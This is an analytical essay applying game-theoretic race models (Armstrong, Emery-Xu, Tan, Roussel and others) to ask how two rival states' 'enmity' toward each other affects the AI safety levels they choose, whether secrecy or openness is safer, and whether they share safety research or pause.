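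The justified risk depends heavily on h, and two studies of AI without a rival imply very different values for it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates the one-off risk of extinction a society should accept for an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The acceptable risk is 35% if each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount of wellbeing. If extra consumption loses its value faster, it is 4.9% or 1.9%, depending on how fast. Because the AI's owner has no competitor in this model, the acceptable risk equals 1 − h, so these figures imply an h of 0.65, 0.95 and 0.98. If the AI also halves death rates, the 4.9% rises to 29%.

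Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today. They can expect about 40 more years without superintelligence and perhaps 1,400 with it, so building it lengthens their expected lives at any risk below 97%. That implies an h of about 0.03, at which an Arden with e = 1.5 and even odds would race at any risk up to 89%. But this h comes from Bostrom's simplest model, which compares launching immediately with never launching. People alive today would lose far less from a halt of a few years, and when Bostrom allows for delay, the best wait is often several years if the initial risk is high.

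Yielding may also be less hopeless than the calculation assumes, because Borea might not build the AI. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz, like Rendall and colleagues, doubts that China is set on racing. Suppose e is 1.5, the sides are evenly matched, and the world keeps its current value of 0.5 if nobody builds the AI. If Borea has a 50% chance of building it, Arden should race only at risks below 80%. If that chance is under 28%, Arden should yield even if racing carries no risk.

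### Extinction as the zero point

Jones calls setting the value of death to zero a "free normalization". The choice of zero is harmless because adding the same amount to the value of every outcome never changes which act is best. But the difference in value between extinction and the other outcomes can change which act is best, and it is easy to get wrong.

Suppose Arden's leaders have thought only about their own citizens. They value their own AI at 1, extinction at 0 and Borea's AI at −0.5, so e is 1.5. Then they remember that extinction would also kill everyone else and prevent all later generations, and they subtract 2 for that loss, which puts extinction at −2. Borea's victory, at −0.5, is now halfway between extinction and Arden's own victory, so e falls to 0.5. For an equal contender, the limit against yielding drops from 100% to 47%. Subtracting more than 0.5 would have been enough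 to bring e below 1.

Economic models can leave out this loss too. Jones's model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, though Jones acknowledges that many people consider them different. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that how individuals spread their spending over time may reveal little about how much existential risk humanity would accept.

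A deeper objection is that any world is at least as good as none. In 1958 the writer Irving Kristol asked whether "no world should be preferable to some worlds". A magazine editorial of that year, *quick and the dead*, replied that any sane man forced to choose between Kristol and Bertrand Russell would join the campaign for nuclear disarmament. If the editorial is right, e can never exceed 1. The objection is hard to believe without exceptions, since it implies that a world of endless torture is no worse than an empty one. Even if it were true, the 85% limit for e = 0.9 would still hold.

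### Whether to trust such extreme values

Some people have claimed an enmity above 1. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell wrote that Hook thought it would be better for the human race to end than for Russia to rule the world. Russell was Hook's opponent, and his summary is hard to reconcile with Hook's insistence on a third option. Russell also recalled his horror at hearing Eleanor Roosevelt say in a BBC discussion that she would rather humanity were destroyed than succumb to communism. He checked the next morning's papers and found that he had heard correctly.

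A remark in a broadcast is weak evidence of what someone would choose. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them expected them to give up more. Patients still alive a year later would give up even less. A head of government who judges Borea's rule on behalf of a whole country may likewise overestimate how much its people would give up to avoid it.

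Small mistakes in estimating e matter a great deal when e is near 1. For a contender with a 10% chance of winning, moving e from 0.9 to 1 raises the limit from 58% to 100%.

Jones runs into a comparable problem at the other end of the scale. If there is no upper bound on the value of consumption, an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and prefers models with a bound. Arden's advisers could respond in the same way if their figures implied that they should sabotage their own safety work in a fair race. The minimal account of rationality doesn't require this response, but such a result would be a good reason to check the figures.

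Arden may also be unsure which moral view is right. The values of racing and yielding change in proportion to e, so if the competing views agree about the other two outcomes, Arden can use its average enmity. With a 40% credence in e = 1.5 and a 60% credence in e = 0.5, the average is 0.9. For an equal contender, this uncertainty lowers the limit only from 100% to 85%.

The effect is larger if more is at stake under one view than under the other. Suppose the milder view also includes future generations, which makes every difference between outcomes ten times as large. The combined enmity is then about 0.56 and the limit is 51%. But philosophers have no agreed way of comparing stakes across moral views, and someone who fears vast suffering under Borea could argue that the factor of ten belongs to the harsher view instead.

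### The chance of recovery

The calculation can include Russell's hope that tyranny would end. Let k be the chance that the world recovers from Borea's rule, and suppose generously that a recovered world is as good as one with Arden's AI. Enmity then falls from e to e(1 − k), which is below 1 only if k is greater than 1 − 1/e.

If Arden's enmity would be 1.1 under permanent tyranny, a 10% chance of recovery is enough to make Borea's victory better than extinction. The chance would have to exceed 33% at an enmity of 1.5, 50% at 2, and 80% at 5. A small chance of recovery therefore changes Arden's preference only if its enmity is only slightly above 1. Even a chance large enough to change the preference may make the race little safer. At an enmity of 1.5, a 40% chance of recovery reduces enmity to 0.9, which still justifies an 85% risk for an equal contender. The chance would have to be about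 two-thirds to lower that limit to 47%.

As evidence that bad times can pass quickly, Russell pointed out that only a generation separated the horrible age of Genghis Khan from the admirable age of Kublai Khan. He admitted that Hook could have given plenty of counterexamples, and that his own appeal to hope was not a logical argument.

Hook argued that people could not count on resistance, partly because no free countries would be left to support it, a reason Caplan later gave too. He also argued that a communist dictatorship would set up its own underground to destroy the real one, and that if it alone had nuclear weapons, it could threaten to obliterate any community that sheltered rebels. People would then stop resisting for the same reason they had disarmed.

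This is a strong argument against revolt from below, but Kublai Khan came to power within the ruling family, and a monopoly on weapons doesn't stop a tyrant's heirs from being kinder. Only lock-in of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe would bring k close to zero.

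## How far safety falls as enmity rises

Once Arden decides to race, it must still choose how carefully to do so. The risk of catastrophe depends partly on its choice and partly on Borea's. Armstrong and colleagues built their model to study this choice. They considered enmity only up to 1, but their equations still work above it. Safety generally keeps falling as enmity rises, with no sudden drop at 1, although above that point Arden no longer wants Borea's AI to be safe.

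### Trading safety for speed

In the model, each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. The team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. No other team switches on an AI, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

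Suppose Arden has a capability of 0.7 and Borea has 0.6. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, Arden wins and its AI has an 80% chance of working. If Borea then cuts its safety to 0.6, Borea wins instead, but its AI has a 40% chance of killing everyone.

The number μ measures how much ability counts compared with recklessness. When μ is 1, a team that abandons every precaution gains as much as the gap in ability between the worst and best possible teams. When μ is larger, skipping precautions helps less. The figures below are for two teams and a μ of 1 unless noted otherwise.

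### Racing in the dark

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

Suppose all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and Arden considers cutting its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. When Arden wins in place of a rival, it gets an outcome worth *s* on average, where it would have had *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains *se*. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε*se*/μ. The cost is that Arden had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The benefit and the cost are equal when

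*s* = μ/(*en*).

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. This level equals the importance of capability relative to safety, divided by the number of teams times their enmity. If the result is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, and capability and safety equally important, the risk of catastrophe is zero at an enmity of 0.5, 50% at 1 and 75% at 2.

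The derivation still holds when *e* exceeds 1. Even a large change in safety, in either direction, leaves a team worse off, so the result is still an equilibrium. The curve has no jump because Arden's precautions affect only Arden's own AI. If that AI comes first, it either succeeds or causes a catastrophe, and even the most hateful government prefers success. At an enmity of 10, Arden still chooses a safety level of 5%.

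This depends on each side having its own separate risk. If both face the same risk whoever wins, an evenly matched Arden with an enmity above 2 wants its own safety work to fail. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied cases in between. They let the winner's precautions determine a share γ of overall safety and the loser's precautions determine the rest, since a losing project may run dangerous tests too. When neither team knows its capability and the higher score always wins, each then chooses

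*s* = μ(γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*))/(2*e*).

If both sides' precautions count equally (γ = 0.5), the risk of catastrophe at an enmity of 1 is 75% instead of 50%. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider enmity only up to 1, but the formula gives a risk of 92% at 1.5 and certain catastrophe at 2. At an enmity of 2, Arden's precautions help Borea's AI as much as its own, and Arden dreads Borea's success as much as it wants its own. If the winner's precautions count for 80% of the total, safety reaches zero only at an enmity of 5. How fast safety falls to zero as enmity rises therefore depends on the technical question of how dangerous the losing side's unfinished AI is.

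### What the two sides know about each other

A team that knows its own capability but not its rival's can set its safety level accordingly. When two teams compete at enmity *e*, a team with capability *x* chooses safety *s* = *x*/(*e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risk.

If everyone's capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the size of the lead, Δ. Suppose Arden leads and chooses a safety level of *s*. Borea can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of at most *s* − Δ. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to Borea. Borea therefore gains nothing by overtaking if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, and Arden can choose that level without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3, Arden chooses 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5 and 0.3 at an enmity of 1.

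When enmity is above 1, Borea would rather cause a catastrophe than let Arden succeed, so it is willing to drop its safety to zero, the minimum, to overtake. Arden can stay ahead by setting its safety just below its lead, and this works as well at an enmity of 10 as at 1. The average lead between two random teams is one third, so Arden's safety also averages about one third, and the risk stays at 67% however high enmity rises.

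| Enmity (*e*) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each side knows only its own | Risk if both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 78% | 67% |
| 3 | 83% | 83% | 67% |

For enmity up to 1, the limit Armstrong and colleagues set, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities. They concluded that this is always so, but above 1.5 openness is safer than complete ignorance. Teams that know nothing always have to worry that a little more speed will decide the race, and they worry more as losing gets worse. A leader that can see the size of its lead knows exactly how cautious it can be without losing it.

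Modern AI laboratories can measure their own models, so complete ignorance is unlikely. Ordinary secrecy, in which each side knows only its own strength, becomes more dangerous than openness once enmity exceeds 1.

The 1.5 threshold depends on the number of teams and on μ. Openness becomes safer than ignorance at an enmity of 1.2 with five teams, and at about 1.7 with two teams and a μ of 2. Extra teams also increase the danger. Under ignorance, at an enmity of 1, five teams run an 80% risk, compared with 50% for two. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reaches a similar result in a different way, by showing that a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

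When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the laggard's enmity, not the leader's own. If Arden leads Borea by 0.2, it can choose a safety level of 0.8 when Borea's enmity is 0.25, but only 0.2 when Borea's enmity is 1 or more, even if Arden has no enmity toward Borea.

Openness is the better of two terrible conditions here, but it still leaves a 67% risk. It keeps the risk from rising further only because a laggard in the model has nothing else to try once it has given up all its precautions, whereas a real laggard could attack.

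### Luck and secrecy

In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a higher score only improves a team's odds. Their decisiveness parameter, *m*, measures how much the score matters. If *m* is zero, chance alone decides the race, and as *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to help a team win. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. In less decisive races, teams that can see they are far apart become more careful.

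Luck also weakens the case for openness above an enmity of 1. With an *m* of 5 and an enmity of 2, the published payoffs imply a risk of about 76% when capabilities are public and 66% when no one knows any team's capability. A laggard can now win by luck, so staying just ahead no longer makes the leader safe. Openness would still become safer than secrecy at a high enough enmity, but that level would be well above 1.5. The claim that secrecy is more dangerous between bitter enemies is therefore strongest when ability reliably decides the race, for example when the team with the larger computer wins.

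The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss give mixed evidence on whether better information prevents races. In 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build missiles. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. In both cases, better information might have prevented a race. But the very public launch of Sputnik started a space race, while South Africa's secret nuclear programme didn't start a race. These examples illustrate the model better than they test it, since each race had many causes and nobody measured the enmity.

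A static model also leaves out the damage that secrecy does over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a growing chance of a disaster that ends all their profits. They can sometimes restrain each other, because each can see when the other speeds up and respond. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. A firm that falls behind in this game still earns something, so its enmity is below 1. A hidden head start should be at least as tempting to a firm that dreads its rival's success.

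*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can also wait and learn, and finds that a close race between bitter rivals can be safer than one with a clear leader. This is the opposite of the Armstrong result, where a small lead forces the leader to be reckless. A capable state that has fallen behind sees cutting corners as its only chance, whereas one that has caught up still has a chance if it waits. The paper explicitly restricts its analysis to enmity below 1, and within that range greater enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

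### When the size of the disaster doesn't matter

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms hold back if the danger is high enough, and Roussel and colleagues find the same for states if uncontrolled AI is harmful enough. In Tan's model, however, the payoffs are such that the size of the disaster deters nobody.

The side that deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability π its AI is aligned, and it receives a prize *V*, less a share *S* that goes to the follower. With probability 1 − π the AI is misaligned, and both sides suffer a loss *D*. The payoffs are

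leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better whenever the prize is larger than

*I*/((1 − 2*S*)π),

which Tan calls the preemption threshold. But deploying has a positive value only when the prize is larger than the survival threshold,

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π).

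Let *I* = 1, π = 0.5, *S* = 0 and *D* = 10. The preemption threshold is then 2 and the survival threshold is 12. If the prize is 8, the leader expects −2 and the follower expects −5, so each side tries to deploy first although both would be better off if nobody did. All prizes between 2 and 12 are in Tan's suicide region. If *D* rises to 100, the survival threshold rises to 102, but the preemption threshold stays at 2.

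Tan's third proposition has a sign the wrong way round here. The gap that widens as *D* grows is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, and the proposition subtracts them in the opposite order. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives the exact condition for the suicide region to exist, which is that *D* must exceed *IS*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)). If the winner takes everything, any possibility of disaster is enough. (Sharing the prize raises the preemption threshold, which is why Tan recommends it.)

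None of this requires anyone to prefer catastrophe to losing. With a prize of 8 and a disaster of 10, and ignoring the cost of deployment, winning is worth 8, losing 0 and catastrophe −10. The gap between winning and losing is 8/18 of the gap between winning and catastrophe, so enmity is 0.44. Tan contrasts this race, where the rival will deploy anyway, with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not attack can expect to survive. If waiting preserved the peace in the example above, a state would deploy only for a prize above 12, and a worse disaster would make it more cautious.

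In a plain-language article for the Lowy Institute, Tan writes that states race because they view defeat and the loss of sovereignty as "the worse outcome". In the formal model, however, defeat does the follower no harm beyond missing the prize.

### Fear of a careless rival and fear of a competent one

To add the fear of defeat missing from Tan's model, suppose the follower suffers a domination loss *K* whenever the leader's AI works as intended. If both sides are equally good at alignment and the winner takes everything, leading is now better whenever *V* + *K* is larger than *I*/π, and the size of the disaster still cancels out. In the example, any *K* above 2 makes Arden deploy even with no prize.

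It stops cancelling when the two sides differ in skill. Let π_self be the chance that Arden's AI is aligned and π_rival the chance that Borea's is. The advantage of leading over following is then

π_self(*V* + *D*) − *I* + π_rival(*K* − *D*).

Tan studies the case in which *K* is zero. A state that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's then has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It is worth *D*(π_self − π_rival), where *D* is the size of the disaster. If Arden's AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, Borea's has a 50% chance and *D* is 10, Arden's premium is 4. The premium grows with *D*, so the people most worried about extinction can have the strongest reason to hurry.

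Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. As Tan summarises it, Altman argues that US-led AI is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. That sounds more like *K* than the saviour premium, because an authoritarian government with a perfectly aligned AI would still be authoritarian.

Which of the two fears a state has makes a large practical difference. If we again leave aside the cost of deployment, enmity *e* is (*V* + *K*)/(*V* + *D*), so *K* is larger than *D* exactly when *e* is above 1. The table shows Arden's advantage from leading when its own AI has a 50% chance of being aligned, *V* and *D* are both 10, and *I* is 1.

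| Domination loss (*K*) | Enmity (*e*) | Advantage of leading if Borea's AI has a 50% chance of being aligned | Advantage if it has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 1.25 | 11.5 | 13.5 |

If Borea is good at alignment, Arden is less eager to deploy first when enmity is below 1 and more eager when it is above 1. If Arden heard of an accident in a Borean laboratory, it would therefore hurry if enmity were below 1, but could slow down a little if enmity were above 1.

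### Keeping safety research from the enemy

If Arden fears that Borea will lose control of its AI, it can remove the saviour premium by sending Borea its best safety research. Above an enmity of 1, however, Arden would keep that research secret, because Borea's attempt is worth π_rival(1 − *e*) to Arden, and that value falls as π_rival rises. Arden would still do the research, because it wants its own AI to work.

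States already have more ordinary reasons to hold back from joint safety work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that such work could advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, or give the rival opportunities to do harm. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), which is about the government institutes that test AI models, notes that research that makes AI safer also makes it more reliable, so safety work is hard to separate from capability work.

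Those worries can stop cooperation well before enmity reaches 1. Suppose Arden and Borea are evenly matched and each side's AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. Sharing Arden's research would raise Borea's chance of an aligned AI to 90%, but it would also help Borea go faster and cut Arden's chance of winning from 50% to 40%. At an enmity of 0.5, sharing raises the value of the race to Arden from 0.375 to 0.47, but at 0.9 it lowers the value from 0.275 to 0.254.

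But two governments with ordinary worries can compromise by looking for topics that reveal little about capabilities and sharing only those. Above an enmity of 1, choosing topics carefully doesn't help, because Arden objects to Borea's AI being safe.

Stafford and colleagues also object that safer technology can lead people to take more risks. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, a state that is behind can hold back if the most powerful version of the technology it has carries an 18% chance of causing a disaster. If research cuts that chance to 16%, both sides deploy the most powerful version they can, and the overall danger can go up. This happens less often when enmity is high, because hostile states are already reckless. Safety research is therefore most likely to reduce the danger between bitter enemies, who have the least reason to share it with each other.

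Trading safety research is more promising than giving it away. Suppose Arden and Borea each have research that would raise the other's chance of an aligned AI from 50% to 90%, and that trading it leaves them equally likely to win. At an enmity of 1.5, the race is worth 0.125 to each side without the trade and 0.225 with it, because each gains more from making its own AI safer than it loses from making its rival's safer. Equally matched rivals benefit from such a trade at any enmity below 2.

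Arden and Borea would have trouble carrying out the exchange. At an enmity of 0.5, Arden wants Borea to have its research whatever Borea sends back, so neither side has a reason to cheat. At 1.5, Arden does best by taking Borea's research and sending nothing, which is worth 0.325 to Arden. Sending its own research and getting nothing back is worth 0.025. The exchange is then a prisoner's dilemma. Arden could also cheat by sending methods that look sound but don't work, so Borea would have to test everything it received.

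## How each side's fear feeds the other's

Arden's enmity, a fixed number in the calculations so far, is in practice a guess about what Borea would do with a victory. Arden revises the guess as it watches Borea prepare, and Borea does the same with Arden, so two states that only want to be safe can frighten each other into a race.

### Safety for one side, danger for the other

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) observed that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states have fewer harmless precautions. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but any navy that strong could also seize Germany's colonies and trade.

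Jervis thought the main driver of the dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side arms. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. When the United States debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents believed the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe would then be "all but certain". The two camps disagreed about how bad it would be to come second, which is what enmity measures. Jervis added that coming second is worse when the states have very different values and ideologies.

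The dilemma also depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend. If attacking is easier, a state that waits may lose everything, so even peaceful states arm and strike early. Most European leaders in 1914 believed attacking was easier, and they rushed their armies into offensives. They soon learned that trenches and machine guns made defending easier, but by then many soldiers had died in those attacks.

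How much states fear each other also depends on whether they can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Forts can't be used to invade, so a state that builds little else shows that it is not planning a conquest. When attack is easier than defence and the two kinds of preparation look the same, Jervis calls the situation "doubly dangerous".

### One machine for cure, conquest and protection

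AI would be dangerous for two reasons if the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The owner could disarm the other side, and nobody could tell from the system itself what the owner meant to do. A system that can design a vaccine can probably also design a pathogen, and one that finds flaws in software can be used to repair or exploit them.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. It would need the very largest data centres, and the economy would not yet depend on it. But Borea could know that Arden is building a superintelligence and still not know what Arden wants it for. Arden's government may not have decided, and even if it has, the next one could decide differently.

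A purely protective project might alarm Borea most. Nuclear powers are fairly safe from one another because each could destroy the other in return. Jervis pointed out that defence then works like offence, since a state that could shield its cities from missiles could attack without fearing retaliation. If Arden built an AI only to shoot down missiles, Borea would lose its main protection, the threat of retaliation.

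Public statements about AI projects can increase a rival's fear. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's proposal that democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". Many Americans remember 1991 as the year the Cold War ended safely, but officials in Moscow and Beijing remember the collapse of a superpower.

If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a state slightly behind could still defend itself, then coming second is survivable and the dilemma is much milder. Trenches similarly helped defenders hold out in the First World War, but the leaders of 1914 didn't know they would, so this couldn't reassure them. The fear would also spread beyond AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

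### When coming second is worse than nothing

Abraham and colleagues model the race as a game in which two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One country will be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most work. That country gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the danger of disaster.

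Suppose Borea keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, Arden raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also pays c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger, this is a coordination game, and if both countries are careful, neither has a reason to accelerate. Mutual acceleration is stable in both cases, because once Borea accelerates, Arden bears c whatever it does and may as well improve its chance of being first. Tan's model, where the size of the disaster cancels out, works in much the same way.

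Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, meaning that the second country still benefits from AGI, but the formula also works without this assumption. Suppose x is 0.3, A is 10 and c is 3. If B is 2, accelerating gains Arden 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is less than c, so careful development is stable. If B is −10, the gain is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which exceeds c, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The switch happens at B = −5. A worse outcome for the loser is enough to cause it, even if the technology and its risks stay the same.

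If catastrophe has a value of 0 on this scale, a B of 2 means an enmity of 0.8, −5 means 1.5 and −10 means 2. A fixed cost c of 3 equals what a winner loses from a 30% chance of catastrophe, but the model also subtracts 3 from the loser's payoff, even though a loser with an enmity above 1 would prefer catastrophe to losing. If we replace c with a 30% chance of catastrophe, the prisoner's dilemma begins at an enmity of about 1.03 instead of 1.5. The published version therefore makes restraint between bitter enemies look more stable than it would be.

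In a second version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and both countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. Restraint can survive if careful development earns enough. With a B of −10, a country gains 1 more than it loses by accelerating. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and the countries choose their pace once and for all, restraint is stable as long as staying careful earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance per round, the difference must be at least 1. Enemies would therefore find restraint harder as AGI got closer.

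Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that the United States and China sabotage each other in the simplest game, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Possible surprise weapons and first strikes make things worse. Cooperation could become possible when Root adds shared dangers such as misaligned AI. This is reasonable to hope for with most rivals, but a shared danger does less to restrain states that fear each other more than they fear the danger.

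### Pausing in four worlds

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state can race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the state wins. Pausing carries no such risk, and a state that pauses can still win because it keeps developing safely. They base the 15% partly on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as extinction.

How much racing improves a state's odds depends on σ, which measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build the technology. If σ is 0.1, a fairly low value, a racing state beats an equally capable pausing state 82% of the time.

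Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Trust, both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. In Preemption, both race. The table uses e = W/(1 + C) to convert their winner's advantage W and cost of catastrophe C into enmity. It assumes that both states have the same enmity and that σ is 0.1. The front-runner has a 90% chance of winning if both states choose the same policy.

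| World | Enmity if the states are evenly matched | Enmity if the front-runner has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | up to 0.10 | up to 0.21 |
| Trust | 0.10 to 0.39 | never |
| Subversion | never | 0.21 to 0.51 |
| Preemption | above 0.39 | above 0.51 |

For a state evenly matched with its rival, pausing is rational only if enmity is at most about 0.39 when the rival pauses, or about 0.10 when the rival races. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, Arden gets 0.75 if both states pause, but 0.79 if it races while Borea pauses.

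These thresholds are low enough that a government would still race against an equal even if it considered the rival's success 60% as good as its own. More uncertainty discourages racing, because extra speed then makes less difference to who wins. If σ is 0.2, the thresholds rise to 0.57 and 0.32.

An enmity above 1 is far outside the range where this kind of pause is stable. At 1.5, pausing together is worth only 0.25, and Arden would respect the pause only if racing carried at least a 75% risk of catastrophe. A country that hostile would prefer a halt in which nobody builds the AI.

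Subversion occurs only when one side is clearly ahead. At an enmity of 0.4, a leader with a 90% chance of winning can rationally pause even while the laggard races, because it still wins two times out of three. The laggard would almost certainly lose a slow contest, so it takes the risk of racing.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters from leading researchers, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the creation of government safety institutes. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), a mutual pause between evenly matched states is stable only if they consider catastrophe at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, which many leaders could plausibly believe.

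But this evidence concerns fear of AI, and enmity also depends on fear of the rival. If losing were three times as bad as the model allows (W = 3), catastrophe would have to be 6.8 times as bad as winning is good. Some of the political evidence is also out of date. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Whether the race is forced

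Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, a project to build it gives that power a reason to attack. A technology that strong would also be very dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people controlling it could end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a trust dilemma.

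They conclude that states could hold back with far less than perfect trust, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. With the payoffs given earlier for their version of the game, Arden should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that Borea will too. But in their worked example, where the risk of losing control is 10%, the United States should hold back only if it is at least 90% sure that China won't build. If the total danger of building were 50%, 50% confidence would be enough, so the trust needed to escape a trust dilemma depends on the payoffs and risks assumed.

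Enmity matters a great deal. Suppose a lasting halt is worth 0.8 to Arden. A state that races alone is sure to win but runs a 30% risk of catastrophe. If both race, the risk rises to 50% and each has an even chance of winning.

| Enmity (e) | Confidence that Borea will halt that Arden needs before halting |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | none |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 62% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 83% |
| 3 | 92% |

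A mutual halt is stable at every level of enmity in this example, because halting together (0.8) is always better than racing alone (0.7). Greater enmity only makes it worse to halt by mistake while Borea races.

Supporters of racing often take the rival's decision as given. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum that did this for a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. It described what would happen if only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

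Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that any rival is certain to race whatever happens, and they take no position on whether a state should race against one that is. If the United States races, China may conclude that it has to race too and that mutual restraint is hopeless, whereas by holding back the United States can still use agreements or deterrence to influence China. They also argued in 2025 that the race had not really begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many advanced models.

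This argument can change the decision even for a state that ranks a rival's victory below extinction. Suppose Arden's enmity is 1.5 and it puts the chance that Borea will halt at 70%. If Arden's choice has no effect on Borea, racing is worth 0.53 in the example above and halting 0.46, so Arden should race. But if racing would cut the chance of a Borean halt from 70% to 10%, racing is worth only 0.18, and Arden should halt.

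Arden can influence Borea this way only if Borea can see what Arden is doing and hasn't yet committed itself. The argument is therefore strongest early, before either government has staked its security on winning.

### Mistaking fear for ambition

How confident Arden should be depends on whether it thinks Borea would be glad to stop if Arden stopped, or would use the opportunity to win. Trusting Borea means believing that it would probably stop. But a frightened state and an ambitious one may both build the same enormous data centre, so Arden may not be able to tell which kind Borea is from what it builds.

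Suppose Arden has an enmity of 1, so it needs to be 71% confident that Borea is peaceful before it will halt. It starts at 75%. Then it learns that Borea has begun a huge project. An ambitious Borea would certainly have done this, and a peaceful but nervous Borea would have done it 70% of the time. Arden's confidence should drop to 68%, so it starts racing. Arden has reasoned correctly, but it may still be wrong about Borea. Borea then sees Arden's new project and reasons the same way.

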